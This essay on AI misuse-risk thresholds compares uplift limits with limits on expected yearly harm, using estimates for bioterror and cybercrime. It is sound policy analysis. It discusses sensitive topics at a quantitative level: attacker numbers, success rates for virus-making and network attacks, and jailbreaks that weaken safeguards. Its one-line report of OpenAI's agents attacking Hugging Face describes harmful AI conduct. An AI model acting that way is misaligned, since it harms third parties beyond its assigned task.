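Righetti's summary tables label the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed section shows that it is the share who get through. That section gives laboratory biologists the higher figure because they can offer a more convincing reason for ordering materials.

The arithmetic confirms that the row gives the share of people who get through. On that reading, about 1.1 million people could make and release a virus with AI's help, which is much closer to the 981,000 that Righetti reports than the 3.1 million we get if the row gives the share who are stopped. So without AI, about 0.26% of science graduates could both make a virus and avoid being stopped. The label implies 0.67% in the version of the table that gives 33% for this row. The text also mentions 50%, but 26% comes closest to reproducing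 his headline results.

The headline results differ between versions. In the abstract on GovAI's website, Righetti gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion. The PDF gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 deaths or about $100 billion. The web version has a higher cost despite fewer deaths because its figures imply about $12 million per death, while the PDF uses $8.75 million. The website's percentages match the reviewers' medians in the PDF.

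His yearly death figures are also medians of many simulated results, although he calls them expected deaths. Multiplying the central estimates gives 3,750 deaths a year without AI (0.15% of 2.5 million), compared with his median of 2,000. The average of the simulations would be higher still. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), his published ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. A limit on expected harm should be compared with the average, so using the medians would understate the AI system's modelled risk by a factor of about four.

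### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

The table of inputs is enough to separate attempts from success. The following figures are calculations from Righetti's central values, not results he reports.

Multiplying the number of people by the share who try gives about 2.6 attempts a year without AI and 5.2 with it. The average chance that an attempt causes an epidemic rises from about 0.06% to 0.22%. The sevenfold rise in yearly risk therefore comes from twice as many attempts, each about 3.5 times as likely to succeed on average. The baseline of 2.6 attempts is about six times the recorded rate at which lone individuals have sought any biological agent other than a toxin, though the record probably misses many cases.

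The averages hide large differences between the groups. Laboratory biologists make one attempt every 22 years, but they account for about 74% of the baseline risk because they are much more likely to succeed. With AI, their share falls to 21% and science graduates account for 60%. People in the third group make most of the attempts in both cases but account for at most about a fifth of the risk.

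Adding Righetti's changes one at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Other people's laboratory success also rises to 1% | 0.57% |
| Laboratory biologists' success also rises to 40% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

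A trial with science graduates could measure only the first of these changes, and that change alone makes an epidemic about three times as likely. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's judgement about how AI would affect people outside the trial and how many more people would try.

The order of the changes affects how much each seems to add. If graduates and other people became twice as likely to try but no more likely to succeed, the yearly chance would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%. The same doubling adds 0.45 percentage points when applied last, because by then each attempt is far more likely to work. In Righetti's simulations, too, raising both factors together does much more harm than raising either alone. He warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

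Another problem is that the trial lasts three months, while Righetti counts anyone who puts in one month as having made an attempt. He estimates that only 32% of those people continue for three months. If the 10-point gain applied only to that 32%, science graduates' success rate would rise by about 3 points, and the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.14%.

Harm per success can change as well. In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance rises only slightly, to 1.3%, while deaths go from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A trial of laboratory skill wouldn't detect this increase in harm.

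### Nine models of cyberattack

Cyber researchers have better records to start from. Murray and colleagues, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, built nine models, each for a different type of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The baseline, which describes attackers who make little or no use of AI, comes from threat intelligence and past cases. An expert in the relevant field checked each model.

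To account for AI, the method uses scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplied the factors many times, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges. In principle, evaluators can test a new system on the same tasks and use its scores to estimate yearly damage without consulting the experts again.

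In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both sets. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

Small gains in several factors can multiply into a large one. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, expected damage roughly doubles, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A study of the success rate alone would find an uplift of 1.2 and miss most of the increase.

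The numbers are provisional, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact values for decisions. The panel of nine human experts covered only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the team used language models that imitated experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Cybench, one of the two sets of tasks, is also close to its ceiling. Anterola and colleagues report that the best systems now solve about 93% of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong system from a much stronger one.

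### A dollar figure for public access

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage. They divide an estimated $500 billion in current yearly damage among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each type, they multiply the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible by the success rate of those attempts and the damage per success.

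For phishing that steals login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. They assume 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success causes $10,000 in damage, which adds $19.2 billion in damage a year. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, which adds $12 billion a year.

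The 60% is one of the few inputs that come from a test, in which Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in six of ten runs. The 60% figure affects only the ransomware estimate and a similar one for data theft, which together account for $18 billion. If Mythos Preview had never completed the attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, almost all of it from high-volume crimes such as phishing and email fraud. For those crimes, the researchers assumed both the number of extra attempts and their success rates.

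Their calculation also leaves out the harm that uplift studies are designed to measure. It counts extra attempts but assumes that attacks which would have happened anyway succeed no more often. In the earlier notation, it omits N0 × Δp. If existing phishers' success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion. Applying all the assumed increases in success rate to existing attacks would add about $96.5 billion, which is more than the published total. Anterola and colleagues say that their success rates apply only to the extra attempts, so the omission is deliberate, but it means that the $67.9 billion is not an estimate of AI's full effect on cybercrime.

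Another assumption, that defenders get no benefit from AI, pushes the figure too high, because the same systems can help companies find and fix their own flaws. If better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from the high-volume crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The total is also proportional to the $500 billion baseline, and would range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across that baseline's 90% interval.

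How a company releases the model changes the estimate most of all, through the exposure multiplier described earlier:

| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
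| Use inside the company only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetted access reduces exposure by different amounts for different attackers. Identity checks would keep out nearly all low-skilled criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company, so Anterola and colleagues assume that those hackers retain 9% of their exposure. In the model, added harm is therefore about 200 times lower with vetted access than with public access. That result depends on exposure levels that they describe as their own uncited estimates and treat as targets for auditors to check. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, for example, a company would have to show that its controls cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

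### Why the same method gave no biological limit

Anterola and colleagues also applied the formula to biological weapons, but they didn't assign values to the attempt rate or the harm per success. In cybercrime, they can check the result against a total from incident reports and victim surveys, even if the individual factors are guesses. For sophisticated biological attacks, they treat the number of attempts as effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and casualties are hypothetical. Experts could refine their estimates of all three, but there is no record to check them against.

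They also lack a standardised biological test that covers many stages in one run, as the simulated network does for cyberattacks. AI systems already score near the maximum on some planning tests. The stages that depend most on physical materials or hands-on skill, such as acquiring materials and producing a usable weapon, have few or no agreed tests.

Their proposed future biological limit would apply when simulations based on expert estimates showed that AI had raised the success rate by more than a set ratio, such as a doubling, with the gain coming from those harder stages. Although they began by aiming for a limit on expected harm, this limit leaves out the attempt rate, so it is the kind of threshold that companies already use.

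Righetti faced the same lack of evidence but still published an estimate, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with AI. An interval this wide can still help someone decide whether the risk deserves any attention, since even the low end is more than a thousand deaths. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular system is just above or just below a limit.

### Asking for the yearly risk directly

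Another approach is to ask experts for the yearly risk and let them decide how to account for the number of attackers. Williams and colleagues (2025) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute, in the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters that Righetti also used. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems reached certain abilities in biology.

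These figures are close to Righetti's, but they cover any epidemic caused by people, including one started by a state or a laboratory accident. His model covers only lone attackers. If both estimates were right, lone attackers would account for about half of the baseline risk and most of the risk with AI.

The two estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti used the survey's answers about persistence, laboratory skill and willingness to attack as evidence for his own inputs. He overrode some of them, especially the very high answers on how many people would try, so his model doesn't just repeat the survey.

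When experts disagree sharply, their median answer can also be one that almost none of them believes. The survey asked whether a virus design that could cause an epidemic already exists, and the answers split between a confident yes and a confident no. Righetti gave those answers little weight.

### The dispute over multiplying factors

One objection, raised when SaferAI's work was discussed on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, is that judging the total risk directly would be better than multiplying many guesses. Every added factor is another chance to be wrong, and someone who considers the whole problem can use knowledge that doesn't fit into any factor.

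Some of the results above support this objection. Anterola and colleagues used two methods to estimate the chance that an AI system completes a network attack. A test gave 60%, while multiplying the estimated chances of seven steps gave 8.4%. The test starts inside the network, but leaving out the step of getting in raises the product only to 14%. They borrowed the step estimates from a study of ransomware, which may have different bottlenecks from the network takeover in the test.

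Righetti found an even larger gap. Using error rates from non-biological tasks, he calculated that about 0.02% of science graduates could make a virus, compared with about 1% from the survey. He regards the error-rate calculation as a highly uncertain check. He notes that multiplying the steps' success rates as if they were independent tends to give too low a result, since people who pass the early steps are usually more capable.

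But errors in separate factors tend to partly cancel out. Suppose that each of five estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, and that the errors are unrelated. Some will be too high and others too low, so the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12, not the 243 that would result if every error went the same way. A bias shared by all the factors doesn't cancel out. If a cautious analyst sets each of the five estimates only 1.5 times too high, the product is nearly eight times too high.

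Murray and colleagues defend multiplication mainly by arguing that it helps people disagree productively. Once experts have published a number for each factor, they can see where they disagree and collect evidence on that point. Two experts who give 0.3% and 3% as direct judgements might disagree about how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how the question defines an epidemic, and their totals don't show which. Multiplying doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions with similar models.

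Direct forecasts have their own weaknesses. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 when they have never seen the event, and outcomes rarely show whose forecast was right. In a 2005 survey, for example, experts put the chance of an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five years at 50%, which neither an attack nor the absence of one could have proved wrong.

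Righetti's review comes closest to comparing the two methods. Each of the 11 reviewers estimated the separate factors, saw the total they implied, and then gave a final judgement, which could differ. Several chose a different total, but overall the implied total approximated their final views well. This shows that the reviewers found the implied total believable, not that it was accurate. People also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

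The choice also affects how a regulator can use new evidence. If a trial finds that AI adds 5 percentage points to science graduates' laboratory success instead of 10, anyone can put the new figure into Righetti's model. With his other assumptions unchanged, the yearly chance falls from 1.14% to about 0.82%. A direct forecast of 1.5% has no separate factor to change, so the regulator would have to ask the experts again and trust that they weighed the trial correctly.

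## How does the choice change which models cross a limit?

An AI model can be far over a conditional limit and well under an unconditional one, or the reverse. Suppose a regulator is choosing between a conditional limit, which lets a model raise the success rate of a misuse attempt by at most 5 percentage points, and an unconditional limit, which lets it add at most $1 billion of expected harm a year.

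Model A helps people make biological weapons. It raises the success rate from 1% to 11%. Somebody makes an attempt about once every 20 years, and a success causes $10 billion of damage. Model B helps criminals break into small companies. It raises the success rate only from 2.0% to 2.5%, but criminals make 2 million attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $200,000. If neither model changes how many people try, the added expected harm is N × Δp × h:

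| | Model A (biology) | Model B (cyber) | Model A, if a success costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift, in percentage points | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | 2 million | 0.05 |
| Harm per success | $10 billion | $200,000 | $1 trillion |
| Added expected harm per year | $50 million | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Over the conditional limit? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over the unconditional limit? | No | Yes | Yes |

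Model A crosses only the conditional limit, and model B crosses only the unconditional one. If a biological attack does $1 trillion of damage, however, A crosses both. The results would be the same if the conditional limit were stated as a ratio, such as a doubling of the success rate, because A multiplies that rate by 11 and B by 1.25.

A model exactly at the 5-point limit would add $25 million of harm a year in A's setting and $20 billion in B's, or 800 times as much.

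An uplift study would also be much more likely to detect A's effect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study needs roughly 100 attempts in each group to detect A's rise from 1% to 11%, but about 14,000 in each group to detect B's rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. A study of ordinary size would probably find no significant uplift from B, even though B adds 10,000 successful break-ins a year.

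The regulator also has to decide which harms to add together. If B's $2 billion were spread equally over three kinds of crime and the limit applied to each kind separately, B would pass. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm in each of six types of cybercrime. The other four types, which include attacks on critical infrastructure and on well-defended organisations, would add about $0.25 billion in total. Those four are the closest to the operations that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, so whether a model exceeded a yearly limit would depend mostly on phishing and fraud. Anterola and colleagues caution that the large share of low-skill crime follows from how they divided the total and is not an independent finding.

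### The break-even attempt rate

A regulator who doesn't know the attempt rate can still calculate how high it would have to be for a model to reach the limit. If L is the unconditional limit, setting N × Δp × h equal to L gives

break-even attempt rate = L / (Δp × h)

The break-even rate for model A is $1 billion / (0.10 × $10 billion), or one attempt a year. For model B it is $1 billion / (0.005 × $200,000), or one million attempts a year. Attempts with A would have to become 20 times as frequent to reach the limit, while attempts with B already occur at twice the break-even rate.

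If a biological attack costs $1 trillion, A's break-even rate falls to 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower would take about 300 years without an attempt.

Cost-benefit analysts have used the same calculation for counter-terrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated how many attacks the extra American security spending after September 2001 would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They divided the extra cost, $75 billion a year, by the product of the loss per attack and the share of the risk that the spending removed, which they put at 45%. The spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year if each caused $100 million in losses, 33 a year at $5 billion each, their upper figure for an attack like the 2005 London bombings, and about one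 a year at $200 billion each, as in September 2001.

Mueller and Stewart concluded that attacks were nowhere near frequent enough to justify the spending, without needing a precise estimate of the true rate. They also chose assumptions that favoured the spending, which makes their result more convincing. A developer who wants to show that its model is under a limit should likewise choose assumptions that count against the model. Mueller and Stewart counted only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas the break-even attempt rate also counts failed attempts.

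Righetti's inputs give a more realistic biological case than model A. In his model, AI raises the probability that a science graduate's attempt causes an epidemic from about 0.05% to 0.57%. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs about $22 trillion at his value of $8.75 million per death. AI therefore adds about $114 billion of expected harm to each attempt, and the break-even rate follows for any limit. The last column compares it with the five estimates of how often science graduates try, which run from 0.01 to 2 attempts a year:

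| Unconditional limit, per year | Break-even attempt rate | Estimates above break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.009 (one every 114 years) | All five |
| $10 billion | 0.09 (one every 11 years) | Two: 0.2 and 2 |
| $100 billion | 0.9 | One: 2 |

The five estimates differ by a factor of 200, but all of them put the model over a $1 billion limit. People who disagree about the attempt rate could therefore agree that the model crosses that limit, but at $10 billion the result would depend on which rate they used. Righetti's other inputs matter just as much. If an attempt were ten times less likely to cause an epidemic than he assumes, three of the five estimates would no longer put the model over the $1 billion limit.

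The formula changes if AI also increases the number of attempts. If AI multiplies the attempt rate by v and raises the success rate from p0 to p1, the break-even attempt rate before AI is L / (h × (v × p1 − p0)). Model B's break-even rate falls by half, to 500,000, if AI increases attempts by 20%, while attempts would have to double for Model A's to fall by about half.

For common crimes, an analyst can estimate added harm without counting attempts, by multiplying today's harm by one less than the uplift ratio. Without model B, 40,000 break-ins a year cost $8 billion, so an uplift ratio of 1.25 adds $2 billion. If today's cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, a 0.2% relative improvement in criminals' success rates would add $1 billion. Almost any AI system that criminals find useful would probably exceed a $1 billion limit on all cybercrime, including systems far below any company's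 cyber threshold. This method doesn't help in biology, where today's expected harm is itself a guess about attacks that haven't happened.

### Crossing a limit without a change in the model

The unconditional verdict on model B depends on criminals, safeguards and defenders, so it can change while the model stays exactly as it was. In this table only some attackers can get at the model's dangerous abilities:

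| Situation | Attempts per year | Share with access to B | Uplift with access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 2 million | 100% | 0.5 points | $2 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 2 million | 1% | 0.5 points | $20 million |
| Vetted customers only, but criminals rent stolen accounts | 2 million | 60% | 0.5 points | $1.2 billion |
| Public release, after companies improve their defences | 2 million | 100% | 0.2 points | $800 million |
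| Public release, after police break up large gangs | 900,000 | 100% | 0.5 points | $900 million |

Model A could cross in the same way. If one widely reported attack inspired imitators and attempts rose from one every 20 years to two a year, the model's added harm would rise from $50 million to $2 billion. A developer that had checked the limit only at release would miss the increase, and if it had released open weights, it could no longer restrict access.

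In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms with different levels of access. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Both forms have the same capability classification because the underlying model is the same. An unconditional limit would require estimating the risk from each form and adding the two estimates. A new jailbreak would raise the estimate for Fable 5, and the theft of a partner's password would raise the estimate for Mythos 5, even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

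Some companies deliberately leave safeguards out when they classify models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Better safeguards can make such a model acceptable to release without changing its classification.

A rival's release can also move a model under an unconditional limit. Suppose another company publishes a model just as useful to criminals as B. Withdrawing B would then prevent very little harm, so B adds almost nothing compared with a world with only the rival. Together, the two models add $2 billion compared with a world with neither. If the regulator splits that equally, each company is assigned exactly $1 billion and neither exceeds the limit, although society bears the full $2 billion.

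Verdicts based on risk given an attempt can also change, because the success rate depends on users' skill and the token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite results in which performance on the AI Security Institute's simulated network improved by up to 59% when evaluators raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. They would therefore fix the budget as part of the limit.

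### When an estimate straddles the limit

So far the example has used single numbers for the attempt rates. When N is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, the range of added harm can easily include the limit. Whether the model crosses the limit then depends on whether the limit applies to the median, the mean or some upper percentile of added harm.

Model A adds $1 billion of expected harm for each yearly attempt. Suppose the regulator replaces its figure of 0.05 attempts a year with Righetti's calculation from extremist beliefs, which gives a median of 0.1, a mean of 0.46 and a 95th percentile of 1.7. A's added harm is then $100 million at the median, $460 million at the mean and $1.7 billion at the 95th percentile. A passes if the regulator uses the median or the mean, and fails if it uses the 95th percentile. With a limit of $250 million, A would also fail on the mean.

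Righetti's full estimate is even wider because the other factors are also uncertain. With AI, the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, with a median of 14,000 and an estimated mean of nearly 60,000. If the limit were 30,000 deaths a year, the median would be below it but the mean would be above it. If the limit were 100,000, both would be below it and only the 95th percentile, 305,000, would be above it.

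The mean is the natural choice for a limit on expected harm. Oddly, though, better evidence can then turn a failure into a pass without changing the best guess. If intelligence agencies narrowed Righetti's interval from a 250-fold range to a 16-fold one around the same median, the mean would fall to about 20,000 deaths and the model would pass the 30,000 limit. An upper percentile also penalises uncertainty, often more heavily. The median does not depend on uncertainty, so under a median rule a developer would gain nothing by learning more about the worst cases.

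The experts who reviewed Righetti's model disagreed with him by much less than the width of these intervals, but the difference matters when he compares his estimate with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He concludes that the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds meet this definition, which he puts at $100 billion. His reviewers' medians rise from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 with AI, and those 6,000 added deaths are worth about $53 billion, which would fall short of that threshold. Either increase would count as severe under the other part of the definition, which covers thousands of deaths. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI defines how bad a harm has to be, and Righetti's figure is an average over years in which usually nothing happens.

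Anterola and colleagues propose opposite rules for the two fields, although both rules apply to conditional measures. In cyber, a developer would have to add safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is above zero. The researchers say this prevents one lucky run from deciding the result. But the exact lower bound they specify is above zero after even one success (about 0.25% for one success in ten runs), so one lucky run would be enough to require safeguards. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the rule 40% of the time with ten runs and 79% of the time with 30.

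The proposed biological limit uses the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, so a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough to cross it. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the pooled statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence of tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile is just under 2 and the 95th is a little over 2. The 2025 models would therefore stay under a limit set at the 90th percentile but cross one set at the 95th, leaving aside the separate requirement that the gain come from the hardest stages.

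Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle uncertainty as a normative choice, like how to weigh harms against benefits. They also warn that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. If a regulator set no rule for handling uncertainty, a company could do this either by skewing the inputs or by choosing the statistic afterwards.

### Cyber classifications in 2026

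Companies publish verdicts about real models, but not attempt rates or harm per success. It is still possible to ask whether two verdicts differ because of the wording of the thresholds, the models' capabilities or the companies' caution. For cyber, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack provides a common measure of capability. Anterola and colleagues compile these results, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run:

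| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | Company's cyber classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None: Anthropic has no cyber threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | High, below Critical |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | None: Anthropic has no cyber threshold |

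Mythos Preview completed the attack more often than GPT-5.5, and Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview meets OpenAI's definition of High. Yet only GPT-5.5 crossed a company threshold. This difference is almost entirely due to the wording of the policies, since Anthropic's had no cyber category. The same thing happened two months earlier, when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got further on average than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but only GPT-5.3-Codex had a classification.

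Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, offering it only to a small number of partners for defensive work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The model's system card states that this decision did not result from the company's scaling policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with expanded safeguards and invited security professionals to apply for access to models with fewer safeguards.

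An unconditional limit could reverse the two verdicts. In Anterola and colleagues' model, public access to a system at GPT-5.5's level adds about $56 billion a year in cybercrime damage, or about $33 billion after applying their guesses for stronger safety filters. Mythos Preview with vetted access adds about $0.32 billion. GPT-5.5 would therefore exceed a limit of $1 billion a year and Mythos Preview would not, even though Mythos Preview is the more capable attacker. The exposure figures are guesses, but the two estimates differ about a hundredfold even with the stronger filters.

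Anterola and colleagues propose setting the limit at a first complete attack, which would also have caught a different set of models from OpenAI's threshold. They say OpenAI and the AI Security Institute each recognised an important threshold when models first completed an attack. But OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 system card that it had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High. GPT-5.3-Codex had not completed the simulated attack in any of its ten runs, so the proposed limit would not have caught it.

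OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 partly by having it use a lot of computation to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against standard configurations. On OpenAI's own practice networks, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. A pass means at least one success in 16 trials, so a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario 56% of the time. This test suits a threshold based on what a model can do at all, but it gives only a rough idea of the success rate.

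About four months later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the same threshold wording. The main explanation is therefore greater capability, though OpenAI may also have become more cautious after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI has also extended the High classification to smaller models. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both cyber and biology. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same two classifications to all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship, Sol, to the cheapest, Luna. This looks like a change in capability, with cheaper models now able to do what only the largest could do before. An unconditional limit might separate Sol from Luna again, because a criminal with a fixed budget could run Luna more often. Whether the extra attempts added more harm would depend on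 how much lower the success rate per attempt was with Luna.

### Biological classifications since 2025

The companies' wording is closer for biology, but their verdicts still differed in 2025. In May, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its threshold for non-novel weapons. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the first uplift level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Anterola and colleagues' account of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

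Caution probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted because they couldn't rule out that their models had reached the threshold. Suppose evaluators at two companies each think there is a 30% chance that their model meets the same definition. If one company treats the threshold as crossed unless it is at least 90% sure the model hasn't crossed it, and the other waits until crossing is more likely than not, they will give opposite verdicts on equally capable models.

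The thresholds' wording may also have contributed. Anterola and colleagues find that all three describe roughly the same people, those with modest training or resources. But Google DeepMind's threshold also requires the uplift to result in additional expected harm at severe scale. A company could accept that its model helps novices a lot and still conclude that it doesn't meet this condition.

It is harder to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was simply less capable. On a test of practical virology questions, where experts score about 22%, Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4 at about 35% and GPT-5 at about 41%, but give no score for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that its successor reached several "alert" thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. If any of those were biological, Google DeepMind had a warning about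 Gemini 3 Pro but still judged it to be below the level itself, which would again suggest a difference in caution.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the clearest case of wording alone deciding whether a model crosses a limit. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, that model and many others already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons. Anthropic still classified the model as below the threshold because it thought the literal reading didn't match the risk the policy was meant to address. It then revised the wording in May. In September, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 against the new version, which concerns replacing rare expert talent, and placed it below that threshold but above the one for non-novel weapons.

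Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the non-novel threshold, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that with these safeguards, the catastrophic risk from such weapons was "very low but not negligible". So a developer can consider a model's overall risk low even if the model may have passed the conditional threshold. Anthropic published no yearly probability that outsiders could use to check this judgement against an unconditional limit.

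Comparisons over time are also becoming harder. In a post updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) announced another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for certain risk areas. A Gemini model assessed since then may therefore have a classification that didn't exist when the company assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

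## Should a limit include the attempt rate?

Including the attempt rate in a limit on misuse risk can change whether a model is judged acceptable. Most AI companies leave it out, and they have better reasons than convenience. Nuclear regulators and the officials who assessed bioterrorism risk for the US government faced the same choice earlier, and their experience helps in judging those reasons.

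### Reasons to leave attempts out

A developer can measure uplift by recruiting volunteers, giving half of them its model and comparing the results. It can't measure intent, because people who want to start an epidemic won't say so in a survey. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, makes a similar point about risk thresholds in general. Aviation regulators can cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little data and little understanding of how their systems fail, so the Forum prefers capability thresholds for now.

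But N affects the harm whether or not a rule mentions it. In the example of models A and B, a 5-point limit permits 800 times as much yearly harm in cybercrime as in biology, and a regulator who adopts it accepts that difference without saying so. Uplift is also hard to measure. The largest laboratory trial could not rule out that AI cuts novices' success rate by three quarters, or that it more than doubles it.

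The argument that outsiders have to be able to check a limit is harder to answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 experts, who generally agreed that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. An auditor can repeat an uplift trial but not an estimate of how many people want to kill strangers. A regulator could get around this by writing a value of N into the rule, leaving only the uplift to check.

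N can also change quickly. Suppose model A is used in one attempt every 20 years, but each year there is a 10% chance that some event, such as a widely reported attack, permanently raises the rate to two a year. On release, the model adds $50 million of expected harm a year, far below a $1 billion limit. By the seventh year, there is a 52% chance that the rate has jumped, and the expected harm added per year passes $1 billion. A 5-point conditional limit would have blocked model A's release without any forecast.

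A regulator could use the highest attempt rate it expects while the model remains available. If the developer can withdraw the model, that period might be the next year or two. Open weights remain available indefinitely, so the regulator would have to guess how often terrorists will attempt attacks in the 2040s.

The most worrying possibility is that a developer justifies releasing a dangerous model by guessing a low N. If a biological attack costs $1 trillion, model A adds $5 billion a year at one attempt every 20 years and fails the $1 billion limit. A company that argued for one attempt every 200 years would get $500 million and pass, and no one could prove it wrong from the sparse public record. Koessler and colleagues warned about this incentive, and many of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were also concerned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not,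 to stay below a threshold.

Companies also use judgement under conditional limits, since they choose the test and decide how much uplift counts as material, but a trial narrows the range of answers they can defend. Estimates of how often science graduates make an attempt differ by a factor of 200, so a company that could choose among them could get almost any biological model under a limit that includes the attempt rate. This objection is much weaker if the developer doesn't choose the estimate.

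### Reasons to count attempts

The basic reason to count attempts is that a high success rate harms nobody if nobody tries. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds can align companies' conduct with society's concerns because they refer directly to harm. A capability threshold can target a capability that turns out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this and acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

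In practice, a regulator can only limit estimated harm. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a capability test that is roughly right about which models are dangerous may prevent more harm than such a limit. Which works better depends on the field. Current losses from cybercrime put some bounds on estimates of cyber harm, but nothing comparable exists for engineered epidemics.

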